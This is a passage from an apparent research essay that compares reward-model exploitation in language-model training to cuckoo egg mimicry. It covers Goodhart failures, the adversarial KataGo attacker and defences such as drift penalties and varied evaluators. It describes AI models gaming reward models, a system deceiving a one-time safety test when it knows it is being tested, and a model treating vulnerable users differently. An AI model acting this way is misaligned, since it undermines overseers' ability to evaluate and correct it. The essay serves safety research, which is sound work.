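Early in training, responses vary a lot in quality, so Var(G) is large and most of the rise in the score reflects real improvement. Quality starts to fall when the errors favour poor responses strongly enough to outweigh that variance. In the previous section's invented example, this happened when the average score passed 1, the score of a good response. So training begins more like courtship, where a showy male may also be a good father, and becomes more like brood parasitism as less real improvement remains possible.

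### Is there an adversary?

AI safety researchers often compare Goodhart's law to adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail. John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Goodhart Game*, objects that ordinary Goodhart failures involve no adversary. The AI selects an input because it seems to maximise something, and that input may happen to be one the AI misjudges. Attackers and optimisers may both push a system away from familiar inputs, but Maxwell thinks they have little else in common.

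He adds that adversarial examples set an impossible standard. If one classifier is 99% accurate, another is 99.9% accurate, and their errors are independent, the first is wrong in about 10 of every 11 cases where they disagree. Anyone with the better classifier can therefore find inputs that the worse one gets wrong, and the only complete defence is never to make a mistake.

Maxwell proposes a different test. A program sees some imperfect examples of an unknown function and must then suggest an input with a high value. Most inputs have negative values, but the program may abstain and score zero. An adversarial example is the special case in which the program must choose between only two inputs, one of which was picked to deceive it. He argues that this situation is rare in the real world.

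That is a good objection for a single choice, but reinforcement learning makes the choice thousands of times, and each round changes the options in the next. After many updates, the reward model is scoring responses that have become common because it rated similar ones highly, rather than a neutral sample. Nobody picked these responses to exploit its errors, but it misjudges a much larger share of them than of the responses it started with.

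A reader of Maxwell's post also questioned whether a close-up of the sun counts as an adversarial example if a cat detector mistakes it for a cat. The reader agreed that this is an error, but thought the picture shouldn't count because it is nothing like the images an attacker would start from. Maxwell counts any input an attacker can find. The picture of the sun is like a dummy egg, crude but effective, while a photograph with a few altered pixels is closer to a cuckoo's egg. A search guided by the detector's errors could produce either, so we can't tell from an exploit's crudeness whether feedback shaped it.

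Manheim and Garrabrant define adversarial Goodhart as requiring an agent with different goals, which gradient descent does not have. But they also include cases in which the regulator creates the problem with an incentive. They call these cobra effects, after a story that officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. In one version, the agent's goal after the incentive is

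G_after = G_before + M_R,

where M_R is the regulator's metric, and the harm comes from the agent pushing that metric into a range where it no longer tracks what the regulator wants. An AI model that starts with no goals of its own fits this formula with G_before = 0. Ordinary overoptimisation is then adversarial in its incentive and extremal in its mechanism, so the two readings are partly descriptions of the same failure.

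If G_before is not zero, the comparison with cuckoos may understate the problem. The FAR.AI essay considers a test that developers use only once, as a final check, so it provides no training signal. A system that knew it was being tested and had long-term objectives might still try to pass by deception, though this would be difficult without trial and error. Cuckoos can't deceive hosts without trial and error, because selection can only spread egg colours that hosts have already accepted. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* argues that designing a smarter-than-human AI not to become adversarial puts much the same strain on designers as an intelligent opponent puts on cryptographers. Unlike the cuckoo comparison, which is about the training process, that argument is about what a trained system might do.

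### Three kinds of training set-up

How well the cuckoo comparison works also depends on whether the evaluator changes and on what the exploiting system is trained to do.

| Set-up | What changes after the evaluator's errors | Closest biological case | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward model | The trained model | Orchids and male insects | Male insects learn to avoid flowers |
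| Reward model retrained during training | The trained model, then the reward model | Cuckoo eggs and their hosts | Developers correct the reward model, whereas hosts evolve because bad judges lose broods |
| Separately trained attacker | The attacker | A cuckoo that uses one host species | The attacker can query its victim, which stays fixed |

A fixed reward model makes the same errors throughout a training run, so training has a long time to refine an exploit. Orchids may have a similar advantage, since the evidence so far suggests that they have adapted to insects without the insects evolving much in response. But male bees learn to avoid the flowers, whereas a fixed reward model keeps overrating the same exploit.

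A refined exploit doesn't have to closely resemble the real thing. The mirror orchid has an unusually strong scent, and a reward model may give higher scores to longer and longer answers. Both are extremal failures, in which a proxy fails at extreme values, and both are caused by an exploiter.

Retraining the reward model works partly because training makes overrated responses more common and therefore easier to find. In the invented example, they begin as one in a thousand responses, so a developer who has people judge 100 responses has less than a 10% chance of seeing one. After five updates, they make up about 6% of responses, and the chance is over 99%. Retraining on the new judgements can then lower the scores the reward model gives them. Hosts benefit from a similar effect, since they gain more from rejecting a type of forgery when it is common.

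*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* describes two ways this defence could fail. Training could exploit new errors faster than people can correct them, or the model could learn responses that mislead the people too. The paper adds that AI assistants that help people judge difficult work would not protect against responses that fool both. A warbler that accepts a cuckoo's egg loses its brood, so selection acts on its mistakes whether or not anyone notices them, but nothing corrects a reward model when every judge shares its error.

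The Go program trained to beat KataGo is the clearest example of an adversary. It gained only when KataGo lost, just as a cuckoo chick survives only by harming its hosts. The researchers chose Go because they expected Go programs to be unusually hard to exploit, since the game is about resisting an opponent and looking ahead should catch many mistakes. The attacker still found errors that ordinary play had not exposed. But unlike a cuckoo, it could query its opponent directly. The result is a warning that a strong system can contain many errors, but it can't be used to estimate how many a language model will find while learning to write helpful answers.

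### What a developer can do that a host cannot

A warbler has no control over how cuckoos evolve, but an AI developer controls both the evaluator and the system it scores. One common precaution is to penalise drift from the original model. Training then maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the original, where β sets the strength of the penalty. If the model can reach any distribution of responses, the best solution is

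new probability ∝ original probability × e^(S/β).

In the invented example, n updates multiplied each original probability by e^(nS) before rescaling. A penalty with β = 1/5 therefore gives the same result as stopping after five updates, with 92% good responses and 6% overrated ones. Halving the penalty to β = 1/10 raises the overrated share to 43%. No comparable penalty keeps cuckoo eggs close to their ancestral colour regardless of what hosts accept.

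To know where to stop, the developer still needs a measure of quality that does not share the reward model's errors. A drift penalty is also less effective against overrated responses that were common from the start.

Developers can also replace an evaluator much faster than a host population can evolve, but making one that is hard to fool is more difficult. The FAR.AI essay describes DensePure, an image classifier built to resist tampering. For 77.8% of test images, its classification was correct and provably could not be changed by very small alterations. When the permitted alterations were three times as large, though still invisible to people, the figure fell to 54.6%. On untouched images it scored 84%, which ordinary classifiers had reached four years earlier. These figures date from 2023, but they illustrate a trade-off much like the one facing a strict host, which throws out more of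 its own eggs.

Another option is to remove the feedback altogether by training a model only to imitate examples. Such a model gains nothing when an evaluator overrates it, but the essay notes that imitation reaches a limit at about human performance. One proposal for exceeding that limit is to let an imitation-trained model consult copies of itself on parts of a hard question. The model then has a reason to avoid questions that would make its copies fail, but if one copy gives a corrupted answer, the error can spread to the others.

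Even an evaluator that plays no part in training can select for flawed models it fails to catch, if developers use it to decide which training runs to keep. Suppose 90% of runs produce a flawed model, and a final audit catches nine out of ten flawed models and passes every sound one. A developer who tries only once will release a flawed model 9% of the time, while one who keeps starting new runs until a model passes will do so 47% of the time. The models learn nothing from the audit, but the developer uses it to select among them, as hosts select among cuckoo eggs by rejecting the ones they recognize.

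Training also differs from natural selection in how it makes changes. A mutation arises at random and spreads only if the animals that carry it survive and breed. Gradient descent adjusts all of a model's weights together, in whatever direction makes high-scoring responses more likely, so it should need far fewer rounds to improve an exploit once training has begun to reward it. But training, like selection, depends on which variants occur, because a response that the model never produces never receives a score.

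### Does evolution tell us anything about training?

Quintin Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that evolution is a bad guide to AI development. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical point at which AI systems suddenly become much more capable while the methods for keeping them safe stop working. Supporters of the idea often cite human history, because human abilities grew enormously in a very short time by evolutionary standards.

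Pope replies that this happened because evolution works on two levels. Genes change slightly from one generation to the next, while each brain learns for a lifetime and then dies. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, and nearly all of that learning used to be lost. Human culture let people pass some of it on, so progress suddenly became much faster. Developers don't train AI by running billions of learning steps, deleting the result and making one small change to the next learner. Pope concludes that once we know the cause of an evolutionary event is missing from AI development, we should stop citing the event at all.

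He compares this to learning about car safety from a company whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other manufacturers might also have to worry about fires, but they would learn nothing useful from that company's crashes.

Reproductive success is also a poor counterpart to a reward score, because the traits that increase it keep changing. Dark moths did better than pale ones in England's sooty industrial cities, and pale ones did better once the air was clean. A developer can reward the same property throughout training, so an AI model might learn it more reliably than animals learned to pursue reproductive success.

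In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object more broadly to arguments of this kind. They say that a recent book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which argues that advanced AI would kill everyone, relies on parables and analogies instead of evidence.

These objections would defeat the argument that AI will exploit its evaluators because cuckoos exploit theirs. They are weaker against the narrower claim that a process can become good at exploiting a check without any intent to do so. Cuckoos show that this is possible, and AI training shares the cause. In both, variants differ, a fallible check determines which become more common, and the process repeats. The two levels in Pope's account do not matter here because the egg's colour does not depend on anything the cuckoo learns in its lifetime. The comparison passes Pope's test of whether the mechanism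 carries over.

The point about changing targets can even support the comparison with cuckoos. A cuckoo's forgery may go out of date as its hosts evolve, but a fixed reward model stays the same while training refines an exploit.

Pope considers learning within a lifetime a better guide to AI than evolution, though he calls that a very low bar. The young Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo may be an example of such learning. If ten Cate's explanation is right, it learns its calls from reward, with its foster parents as the evaluators. But one bird with a small range of calls can't show how many errors a large model might find.

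A cuckoo lineage depends on its hosts in every generation, and any improvement in its eggs can pass to its descendants. An AI model, by contrast, does not need its evaluator once training ends. Developers also usually train new models from scratch, as Pope notes, so a trick that one model has learned has no automatic way to reach the next. It might still spread through data, because developers increasingly train new models on text written by earlier ones. Pope considers this kind of feedback harder to predict over the long term.

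### Could varied evaluators work like egg signatures?

A drongo's egg signature protects it because a cuckoo egg that would pass in one nest fails in most others. Developers could similarly try scoring responses with several evaluators that make different mistakes.

Variety among evaluators differs from variety among drongos. Drongos accept different eggs, so no single cuckoo egg can satisfy them all. Evaluators need to accept the same good responses, or training would have no consistent aim, so only their errors can differ. Suppose each of five evaluators overrates 10% of poor responses. If their errors are independent, all five will overrate only one poor response in 100,000. But if every evaluator overrates the same 2% of poor responses, perhaps because all five learned from similar human judgements, adding more evaluators of that kind will not reduce the share below 2%, and training will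 favour those responses.

The way developers combine the scores also matters. Suppose a good response gets 1 from every evaluator, and a poor one gets 0 from four of them and 6 from the fifth. The poor response wins on average, 1.2 to 1, because of one evaluator's error. If developers use the lowest score instead, the good response wins 1 to 0. But then a single evaluator that wrongly gives a good response a low score can block it, and each evaluator they add makes this more likely.

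Choosing an evaluator at random for each update would not solve the problem. Over thousands of updates, every evaluator would score the model many times, and training would favour responses with a high average score. The prompt must also not reveal which evaluator will score the response. If it does, the model could learn a separate exploit for each one, as the model in the simulated conversations learned to treat vulnerable users differently. A model could thus fit its response to the evaluator, whereas there is little evidence that cuckoos find nests where the host's eggs match their own.

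Evaluators trained separately may still share errors. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* reports that the exploit developed against KataGo also worked against other Go programs, including ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, perhaps because all three use similar methods. But these programs play a game rather than score language models, so the result cannot show how often reward models share errors.

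Evidence is mixed on whether different evaluators share blind spots. Only some of Nguyen and colleagues' fooling images also fooled a second classifier. But in Wen and colleagues' programming task, the students and the automatic check shared a blind spot despite being very different kinds of evaluator.

The evaluators' errors should be uncorrelated, like the features of a good egg signature. Developers could build the evaluators from different data and with different methods, and have some check facts and others judge style. To test whether this helps, they could train one model against a single evaluator and another against a varied group, then compare the two models using human judgements not used in training.

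The same experiment could include a spare evaluator that neither model had trained against. Training against the group should remove most exploits that fool only one member, leaving mainly those that fool them all. If the spare evaluator was built like those in the group, many of the remaining exploits would probably fool it too, making it a poor final check.
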